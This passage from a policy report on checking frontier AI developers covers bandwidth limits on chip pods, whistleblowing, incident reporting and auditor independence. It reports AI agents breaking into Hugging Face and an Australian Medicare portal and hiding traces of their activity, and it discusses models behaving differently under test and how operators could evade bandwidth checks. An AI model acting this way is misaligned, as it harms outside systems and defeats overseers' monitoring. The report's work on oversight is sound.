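Scher and Thiergart analyse another method in detail because it needs no access to code and little new technology. Inspectors would group chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow one to the outside. Developers could still use the pods to answer users' questions, but could not usefully combine them for a large training run.

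The method relies on text taking up very little data. To train one model across several pods, each pod must regularly send and receive an adjustment for every weight. For Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, that is about 810 gigabytes in each direction every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. A pod that only answers users' questions needs about 85 kilobytes a second, so training takes about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

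Training methods designed for slow connections would narrow this gap. Scher and Thiergart allow for pods that exchange adjustments 100 times less often and compress them a hundredfold, which reduces the connection speed they need to 13.1 megabytes a second. Their suggested limit of 125 kilobytes a second is about a hundredth of that, so a 90-day run would take around 25 years. They stress that these figures are only an illustration.

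An operator could cheat by moving data over a hidden radio link. A link as fast as a 5G phone could carry several times the 13.1 megabytes a second, so each pod might need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The operator also needs an occasional fast connection, because loading Llama at the permitted speed would take 75 days. If inspectors opened a fast link every 48 hours, a cheating operator could use it to combine the results of secret training from different pods. This probably wouldn't work well with the methods known in 2024, because each pod would have done about 28,000 steps on its own between connections, far more than the 500 in the published experiments.

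The limits would also block some legitimate work, since images and video contain much more data than text. A government that left the agreement could easily reverse the limits by reconnecting its chips with ordinary cables. This may make it more willing to sign, but it gives the other parties less protection.

Changes in how companies train models are a greater threat to the method. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks look like inference to anyone measuring the traffic. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart speculated that inference might come to account for most of the cost of training, in which case the limits would slow training much less. By September 2026, OpenAI considered reinforcement learning dangerous enough to need its own safety documentation, so a treaty that restricted only the older kind of training would miss an important part of the risk.

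If inspectors had to start soon, bandwidth limits would still be among the better choices. Scher and Thiergart think the limits could be ready in less than two years if inspectors can visit the sites and install cameras.

### Checking a pause

A promise to pause training is easiest to check if the chips are switched off. An inspector can read the electricity meter, look for backup generators and perhaps use a thermal camera. But the same chips may be running services that hospitals and businesses depend on, so a government would probably accept a shutdown only in an emergency.

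Most pauses would stop training and let the rest of the business continue. If OpenAI halted training after a warning from AISI, as it told MPs it could, its chips could switch to serving customers and its electricity use might hardly change. To confirm the pause, an inspector would need bandwidth limits, or records of the work on those chips and a way to re-run a sample of it.

When a pause covers one named model, the developer could also file a cryptographic commitment to the model's latest weights on the day training stops. An inspector could later check that training resumed from those weights. The developer would then gain little from secretly continuing to train that model, because it would have to discard the results. It could still train a separate copy, or keep what its researchers had learned.

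### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Baker and colleagues based their four questions on the framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In both nuclear and AI verification, countries declare what they have, and inspectors check the declarations and look for omissions. Both also depend on materials that are expensive and difficult to make. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which suggests that rivals might one day disclose the locations of data centres. Host countries have accompanied nuclear inspectors throughout their visits and could do the same with AI inspectors. Refusing to cooperate can itself count as a sign of guilt.

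The comparison with nuclear material fails because the world has millions of AI chips, most of them doing ordinary work, and from a distance they are hard to tell from other computers. A cheat also needs less computing each year to reach a given AI ability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink. Baker and colleagues accept that no limit on computing could hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

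A model's weights are also easier to smuggle out of a site than a nuclear weapon, because they fit on a few storage drives. Dismantling a data centre after a secret training run won't eliminate the model if somebody has kept a copy.

Lord Markham's comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. A large training run would be difficult to hide for now, particularly if governments tracked new chips from the factory, but hiding one will become easier. Lord Tarassenko's doubt about enforcement also remains, because the IAEA's experience is that inspectors can report a violation but have to rely on governments to act on it.

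### Training that happens abroad

Physical evidence is most useful to a government when the data centres are on its own territory. Most frontier training happens outside Britain, and British inspectors can't enter a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia without permission. Monitoring under ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* therefore applies to precursors "within the United Kingdom". For everything else, the government would have to show progress towards an international agreement.

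Regulators would have only a partial view even of data centres in their own country. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to* quotes Amro Awad's finding that Britain hosts substantial computing infrastructure, but foreign cloud companies own and operate the overwhelming majority of it. A British inspector could count the chips in a Slough data centre and read the meters, but would need help from a company with headquarters, and perhaps records, abroad to learn what the chips were doing.

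Britain could instead rely on other governments' findings, but only with their consent. According to Westminster Brief, a peer told the Lords in June that any international agreement depended on China being willing and on the Americans, who seemed to prefer leading the race. The Prime Minister hopes for a G20 agreement in November 2027, but the Associated Press reports in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

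Access to the British market gives the government some leverage. A law could require any company that sells a frontier model in the UK to keep the training records Shavit describes, let a verifier re-run parts of the training and account for the rest of its computing. The company could do this at a site in its own country, so British officials would never have to hold the weights. The risk is that the company would stop selling to Britain, or that its own government would forbid it to comply. Another speaker in the June exchange pointed out that the United States had already restricted foreigners' access to some advanced models, and a British government worried about losing access is in a weak position to set conditions. The law would also not reach a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for internal use, unless the duty to account for computing covered all the company's computing.

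Britain can help develop the methods without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes, including some with bodies such as AISI. A data centre can be a useful test site even if it doesn't train a frontier model. AISI could ask a cloud company to run a mixture of training and inference on a few hundred chips in Britain, have one team try to disguise the training, and measure how often a second team with meters and network taps could find it.

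## Reports from staff and records of incidents

Meters and tests detect only the kinds of problems they were designed to detect, so they are little help in checking a developer's claim to have left nothing out. Staff and victims can help because they come across problems without looking for them. A software maintainer caught an agent's malicious code this way during AISI's July tests.

A company's own account can omit warnings from its staff. On 29 October 2026, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers cited a New York Times article about two OpenAI employees. According to the article, the two had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, months before the company's agents broke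 into Hugging Face. Executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On 31 August, OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar, without mentioning these warnings. That answer could have been entirely true and still left Casar unaware of them. A regulator would want to hear from the two employees directly, since this account of the warnings comes from a newspaper article cited in a letter.

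### What former employees told MPs

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists four witnesses who opened the Commons hearing of 13 October. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, had worked at OpenAI, and *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports their evidence. Kokotajlo called the industry's tolerance of risk "catastrophically high". He also said that he had felt pressure to soften his words in public and that some internal research and forecasts had been blocked from publication. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous".

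MPs can only decide whether they share the judgement "catastrophically high", but a regulator could settle whether OpenAI suppressed research by asking it for the drafts and the emails about them. Both men had left OpenAI by the end of 2024, and Adler acknowledged that the culture may have changed since. Their evidence is therefore more useful for showing what a developer can keep secret than what OpenAI was doing in 2026.

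The financial pressure on OpenAI's staff had become public two years earlier. Employees at such companies receive much of their pay as shares that "vest", or become theirs outright, over time. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* quotes a former employee, Jacob Hilton, who said that OpenAI had threatened in its contracts to take away people's vested shares if it fired them for cause, which included breaching confidentiality. Departing employees had also had to choose between their shares and the right to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped that condition in 2024, and Altman said it had embarrassed him.

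Thirteen current and former employees of leading developers, including Kokotajlo, then signed an open letter asking for protection. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers, whom the press named as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account. In September OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about the internal design of its models, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set messages to disappear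 in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. The company dismissed all three a week later.

Two of them linked this to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, so speaking to evaluators was part of his job. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email through an account permission she had asked the company to remove. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, includes their statements.

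OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' open letter did not mention. The company did not say what the breach was, and thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* points out that it did not claim to have told the researchers either. All three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

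Nobody outside OpenAI can decide between these accounts. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who gives away a model's design, and a disappearing message deletes evidence that could have cleared the sender. But OpenAI has had the results of its investigation since September and could show them to an independent reviewer without publishing them. Until it does, the public has only the company's word that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety.

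The dismissals, whatever the reasons for them, may also have made silence from staff less informative. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Suppose 30 employees know about a serious omission and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 1%, the chance that nobody reports it rises to about 74%. A regulator that hears nothing therefore has some evidence against a serious omission in the first case, but very little when staff are afraid to report.

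### Whom the law protects

| | Who is covered | For what | To whom they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Employment Rights Act | Employees and other workers, including agency workers and trainees | A listed wrong, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety, where disclosure is in the public interest | The employer, a lawyer or a "prescribed person" such as a regulator; the press only in limited cases |
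| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, applicants and former staff | Breaches of listed EU laws, now including the AI Act | An internal channel or a public authority; the public if the authority fails to act in time or danger is imminent |

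Suppose an engineer discovers that her company is breaking its own published safety policy. California law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so she could report the breach under SB 53, but only if managing such risks is her job. In Britain a voluntary policy creates no such duty, so she would have to rely on another category of wrongdoing, probably danger to health and safety. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) explains that she must reasonably believe the wrong has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. If she thinks there is a 2% chance of a disaster, she has an excellent reason to speak, but may struggle to call the disaster likely.

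She also has no obvious regulator to report to. Britain has no AI regulator, so she would need to find an existing one whose remit covered her concern. To be protected when reporting to a regulator, she must reasonably believe that her information is "substantially true", a test she would not face if she told her employer. The government is consulting on whether to drop this test and whether to add AI risks to the list of wrongs. Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) adds that ministers are considering a duty on larger employers to have whistleblowing procedures, and a scheme to pay rewards to corporate whistleblowers. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027.

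Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) warns that a lower threshold could bring more speculative allegations. That is a drawback, but someone who has seen only one part of a large system can rarely be sure what the rest does, and a regulator with access to records can find out.

These three laws are of little use to an employee who takes a concern to a private evaluator such as METR, because none of them treats an evaluator as an ordinary recipient of such reports. A bill pending in the US Senate would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a specific danger, even if the company had broken no other law, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

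Non-disclosure agreements also deter staff from reporting. In Britain they are void where they would prevent a protected disclosure, but an employee has to judge beforehand whether her disclosure qualifies, and may lose a lot if she is wrong. In November the Prime Minister proposed to free victims of crime or workplace harassment from these agreements. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, asked him to also protect people who know about dangers in AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026). Meta disputes her allegations about the company.

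### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a Services Australia portal that holds statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* reports that the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, though OpenAI said the agent had not accessed any individual medical records. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. It later apologised for the incident and the delay.

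The intrusion went unnoticed for 44 to 74 days, depending on which day in August OpenAI found it, and OpenAI then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have known one to five weeks earlier. Services Australia could have used that time to change the exposed credentials and check whether anyone had used them. A 15-day deadline might have made no difference, because if OpenAI found the intrusion on 31 August, it reported within ten days.

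Most of the delay came before the company discovered the problem, when a duty to report what it knows would have had no effect. Such a duty also gives a company a small reason not to look for problems. A better rule would require developers to monitor their agents and search the records regularly, and would count the reporting deadline from when a competent search would have found the problem.

June is also when earlier knowledge might have mattered most. If OpenAI had noticed the intrusion within days, it would have known almost three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents could get into other organisations' systems. A report to a government would not by itself have prevented that attack, but it might have led somebody to ask why the company's monitors had missed the intrusion, which was close to what the two employees had reportedly been telling executives.

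### Incident duties and near misses

| Existing duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury after theft of weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable public authority | Only in the case of deception |
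| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code, also a serious cybersecurity breach | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Generally not |
| UK data protection law | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours after the company becomes aware | The data protection regulator | No |

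The Medicare intrusion is a poor fit for these triggers. Nobody was hurt, and the agent apparently took no patient's records. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest, but the system was in Australia. SB 53's deception clause could apply to some of the summer's other incidents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, the security company Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI agents had hidden traces of their activity after getting into government websites. The developer could still argue that this behavior did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

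Legislators have started to ask for wider reporting requirements. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), MPs asked whether companies would accept mandatory reports of deceptive behaviour, evaded safeguards, unauthorised replication and signs that human control was failing, all of which can happen without harming anyone. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, an Australian parliamentary committee wants developers to track incidents and report them promptly, with clear deadlines.

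Incident records should include near misses, because they reveal the same weaknesses as disasters with much less harm. But a company running millions of agent tasks might block thousands of forbidden actions a week, and a regulator that received a separate report on each would soon stop reading them. The regulator could instead ask the company to report promptly whenever an agent affects an outsider or gets past a control, and to send monthly totals of blocked attempts and tasks. It could use these totals to calculate the rate of blocked attempts, which it could not do from individual reports alone.

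### How much a report proves

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often something happens. The Prime Minister told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Attacks may have become more common, or victims may have become better at recognising them. OpenAI has said it notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access tied to its systems, as Geo.tv's *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from that number because they don't know how many tasks the agents carried out.

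Two independent lists can still give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing. Suppose a developer lists 100 intrusions, and victims who have not seen that list report 20, of which 16 are on it. The developer's list includes 80% of the victims' cases. If it includes the same share of all intrusions, the total is about 100 / 0.8 = 125, and about 25 are missing from the list. The true number is probably higher, because developers and victims tend to miss the same hard-to-detect intrusions.

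Employees may also misunderstand a system they see only part of, and people who leave in anger may exaggerate. Witnesses may have a professional interest in the subject. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, and Adler co-founded a company concerned with AI standards. These roles do not make them wrong, and employees who stay also have an interest in the value of their shares.

These weaknesses matter much less when a single counterexample would refute the developer's claim, because an authentic log containing one is equally strong evidence even if the employee who pointed to it is biased. An employee's word alone should prompt an inquiry but is not enough to decide its outcome.

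### Confidentiality and protected channels

Companies have sensible objections to letting staff talk freely, since a rival could copy a training method and a criminal could use an unrepaired weakness. On 4 December, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined on Anthropic's behalf to give the Commons committee METR's unredacted report, for the reasons the company had already given in public. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify refusing to share it in confidence with a scrutiny body, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

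Byrne's distinction also answers most objections to whistleblowing, provided the recipient can keep a secret. A regulator could have a small, security-cleared team to take reports from contractors and current or former employees. The team could accept anonymous messages and reply with questions. An employee could tell the team that the monitoring records for a certain week were worth reading, without needing to copy any documents. The regulator would then use its own powers to request several weeks' records, so that the company could not easily tell which week had interested it or who had suggested it. After an incident, the developer would tell the victim and the regulator at once, and the regulator would withhold technical details from the public until the weakness was fixed.

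The company could still dismiss people who sold secrets or gave them to the press. But if it dismissed someone who had used the channel or worked with an evaluator, it would have to give written reasons and show its evidence to an independent reviewer. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. One such rule could move those conversations from disappearing messages to a recorded system that the regulator holds and the employer cannot read. An employee accused of giving away a secret could then prove what she had said.

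## What other industries show about auditors' independence

An assessor has a reason not to upset a developer that chooses it and pays its fee or controls its access. The evaluators now working inside AI companies may resist that pressure, but nobody has measured how strong it is. In India, economists measured this pressure on pollution auditors by changing who hired them.

### The experiment in Gujarat

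In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams needed science degrees and new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for a false report.

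*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

With the board's help, the researchers ran a trial in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

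1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

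Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. About 56% of these new readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85% as compliant, so about 29 in every 100 were falsely reported as legal. For airborne particles, the auditors had put 73% of plants just under the limit, but the colleges found only 19% there. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5 in every 100 readings.

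In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Across the trial, the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants that hadn't chosen the firm than at plants that had. The result therefore isn't explained by better auditors choosing to join the new system.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the reduction was clear only for water. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The board mainly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear. Honest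 audits seem to have changed behaviour mostly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

### What Gujarat kept and what it left out

The researchers had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so they tested them as a package. As a result, nobody knows how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the re-checks or the accuracy pay. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

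Accuracy pay alone probably wasn't enough to keep auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit. An auditor who invented the readings would save that money and lose at most 17,500 rupees in accuracy pay. Honest auditors must have had some other motive, such as fear of losing their certification.

3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but had not introduced on-site re-checks by 2019. Officials scrutinised the audit reports instead. If nobody re-measures the pollution, even a randomly assigned auditor can save money by inventing readings, so the trial's 80% figure doesn't show how well the permanent system works. Two other Indian states considered versions of the reform but made no changes.

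A regulator that copied Gujarat could easily leave out re-checks too. Random assignment needs little more than software once auditors exist, but re-checks need skilled people every year, and existing auditors may resist them.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

European authorities approved new car models using a standard laboratory test, which didn't show how the cars behaved on the road. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the emission limits in that test. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of breaking clean-air law. It had found that Volkswagen programmed its engines to switch on the emission controls only during laboratory tests, according to Antolini in *Environmental friendly vehicles*. The American case covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, European Sources Online reports, so the software had gone undetected for years.

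A European Parliament inquiry found that the European Commission and national governments had known for more than a decade that diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides differed markedly between the laboratory and the road. Yet according to L24, national authorities ran only the standard tests, so none of them searched for software of this kind.

Gujarat's reforms would not have solved this problem. An honest tester, assigned at random and paid from a central pool, would have got the same clean result from the same test, as would anyone who repeated it. The authorities needed a test that the car could not detect.

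The EU has since made it compulsory to test cars already on the road, and the Commission can now test vehicles itself, suspend or withdraw approvals and impose penalties, according to the European Court of Auditors. The European Parliament's *Recommendation following the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* also called for road tests over a wide range of temperatures, speeds and altitudes, which would make the test harder to anticipate. In 2017, however, governments deleted a proposal to stop carmakers paying testing services directly, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment's *MEPs and Commission must stand up for citizens*.

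An AI model that recognises a test may behave differently even if no engineer intended it to, so the developer could be as mistaken as the regulator about how the model normally behaves. An evaluator therefore needs to be free to change its tests without telling the developer, and needs records of what the model does in ordinary use to compare with the test results.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending the certificate of an older aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Boeing employees did some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot.

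The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing withheld crucial information about its MCAS software from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and assumed that pilots who didn't know about the software would cope if it malfunctioned (Plane & Pilot, *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*). AirInsight (2020) reports that Boeing dismissed or inadequately addressed concerns about MCAS raised by people inside the company. A 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). The full account came out only after the crashes, through an 18-month congressional investigation.

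The FAA was a public body with legal powers, and Boeing could not replace it with a more lenient regulator. But the FAA had let Boeing's staff do part of its job, and it sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Authorities grounded the MAX after the crashes, and the House committee demanded "a more aggressive certification and oversight structure", according to AVweb's *House Committee Faults Boeing, FAA For MAX Crashes*.

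An AI regulator would have the same reason to delegate as the FAA did, since the company's engineers know the product best. Employees can reasonably collect and explain evidence, provided that somebody else decides which evidence to ask for and whether it is good enough. When a developer describes a new model as a small change to an old one, the regulator should also check that claim itself, because it can exempt the model from outside evaluation under the EU's code.

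### When cheating pays

In the simplest model of deterrence, a company compares what it gains by cheating with what it expects to lose. Let *G* be the gain, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. The company complies when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

If cheating is worth £50 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed £500 million to deter it. If verifiers can raise the chance to 50%, a penalty just above £100 million is enough, but at 2% it must exceed £2.5 billion. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation of SB 53 could not deter a company from a single violation worth $50 million, even if detection were certain.

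Here *p* must be the chance that the company is caught and punished. If the regulator penalises only half the cheats it catches, the £500 million becomes £1 billion. More inspections don't necessarily raise *p* much. The Gujarat researchers also studied more frequent inspections, and their summary on Grantome reports only modest improvements in compliance at considerable cost. Inspectors had to visit many additional plants to get a few to clean up.

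The model leaves out several things that matter for AI developers:

- *Reputation.* If exposure would also cost the company £200 million in lost sales, a fine above £300 million is enough in the first example.
- *Honest error.* Anthropic did not know that its bioweapon filters were off for some contractors, so it was not weighing a fine against a gain. A penalty for carelessness might have made it check sooner, but no penalty can prevent every mistake.
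- *Penalties a firm can't pay.* A start-up worth £200 million can't lose £500 million. To deter it with a fine, the regulator would need a better than 25% chance of detection. It could also threaten to stop the company selling its model.

The formula leaves out the size of the harm. A company might gain £50 million by falsely claiming that its model is safe and cause damage worth billions. Where the damage could be that large, a regulator should check the claim before release, because the calculation could fail for any of these reasons.

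### Public and private auditors in nine industries

The Gujarat experiment compared private auditors working under different terms. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Public vs Private Bodies* when the state should do the auditing itself. They compared nine systems, eight American and one European, covering aviation, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, online platforms and three kinds of cybersecurity.

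Public bodies did more of the auditing where an accident could badly harm outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, and where checking was expensive or involved sensitive information. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation, they helped write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the public body supervised the auditors. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive AI tests, including those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could handle most audits of governance and security, along with standard black-box tests.

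This division is sensible, but the comparison with other industries is weak evidence that it would work. Stein and colleagues describe who audits in each industry, but say they did not measure how well the audits work. Aviation is one of their main examples of strong public involvement, yet the FAA certified the 737 MAX under its own system before the plane's two fatal crashes.

Their scoring also leaves AI's position uncertain. They rated each industry from 1 to 3 on factors such as severity of harm, cost of checking and market concentration. Radio devices averaged 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be and how the market develops. The comparison supports using public auditors if frontier AI is as dangerous as nuclear power, but it can't establish whether that is true.

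### How far the lessons apply to AI

Gujarat's lottery covered hundreds of plants and, in its second year, 27 audit firms. Stein and colleagues assume a market of only six advanced AI companies, and OpenAI's November agreements named only four outside assessors. A lottery among four would give a developer a one-in-four chance of getting its favourite, and the assessors would know they might need the same developer's goodwill next year. It would be better for a regulator to appoint the assessor, after excluding any with ties to the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as METR clearly did at Anthropic.

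The shortage of competent evaluators makes re-checks harder too. Re-checking a random 20% of audits at six companies would mean about one re-check a year, and an evaluator might accept the risk of being re-checked. The regulator could instead have a second team re-check a small part of every audit, for instance by re-running some of the tests and reading a random sample of the records. The second team would need the exact version of the model that the first team tested, because a developer can change its model within ten days of an audit, while a factory stays much the same.

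The most serious difference is that AI evaluation has no agreed measure. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same methods, so a consistent gap between their readings was good evidence of false reporting. AISI and OpenAI ranked GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor in opposite orders for unauthorised attacks, and both may have reported their results honestly. If a regulator paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, the evaluators would have a reason to guess that team's findings and withhold unusual ones of their own. Pay for accuracy should therefore depend only on facts that a second team can establish, such as whether the evaluator ran every test it reported and applied its own scoring rules correctly.

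Payment may also matter less in AI than it did in Gujarat. METR takes no fee but depends on developers for access, which they could withdraw after a critical report, much as a plant could replace an honest auditor. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not by itself make METR more independent. The closest equivalent to Gujarat's reform would be for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator and guarantee its access whatever it finds.

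## Who could do the checking, and with what powers

Somebody has to choose an evaluator, guarantee its access to the developer and act on what it finds. In Britain, nobody has the legal power to do these things for a frontier model before its release. Some governments abroad have begun to assign the job, and two parliamentary committees want Britain to do the same, though they disagree about who should do it.

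### Four arrangements

| | Public institute relying on consent | Statutory regulator | Licensed private verifiers | Auditors hired by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | None | Can demand evidence and stop a release, as far as its statute allows | Can refuse a certificate; the state can withdraw their licence | Whatever the contract gives them |
| Access | What the developer offers | What the statute lists, including records the company would rather keep private | What the licensing law obliges developers to provide | What the developer agrees to |
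| Expertise | High, if it can pay for it | Must recruit or borrow it | Spread across firms that can pay market salaries | Often high, and familiar with the company |
| Independence | Takes no fee from developers but needs their goodwill | Needs no goodwill, though ministers or industry may lean on it | Depends on who assigns and pays the verifier | Weak |
| Accountability | To ministers | To Parliament and the courts | To the licensing body | To the client |
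| Working example | AISI | The EU's AI Office | Auditors of American company accounts | Pollution auditors under Gujarat's old system |

AISI's dealings with Anthropic are an example of checking by consent. AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and the skill to test it thoroughly. But if a peer's account in June is right, Anthropic later released a model whose safeguards AISI had got round, and AISI could then only warn people.

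A statutory regulator has more options than a body that relies on voluntary cooperation. If a developer publishes only its favourable test results, the UK's AISI can ask for the rest, but the EU's AI Office can demand them and fine a company that refuses. A statutory regulator is more likely to lack technical expertise than legal powers, since an official who has never trained a model may not know which records to demand.

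Under American law, private firms audit listed companies' accounts and must register with a board that the government oversees. The board can inspect a firm and revoke its registration. This licensing keeps out incompetent auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, so the auditor has some reason to please the company.

The auditors in Gujarat also had degrees and certificates, but when plants hired them, they falsely reported that many were complying with the law. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors have a similar weakness, whether or not it pays them. OpenAI chose the assessors, negotiated what they would see, and has no legal obligation to act on their findings.

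A regulator could combine these arrangements by appointing a private verifier, using AISI to check the verifier's work and keeping the final decision for itself. The Commons committee proposes something close to this.

### What AISI has, and what it lacks

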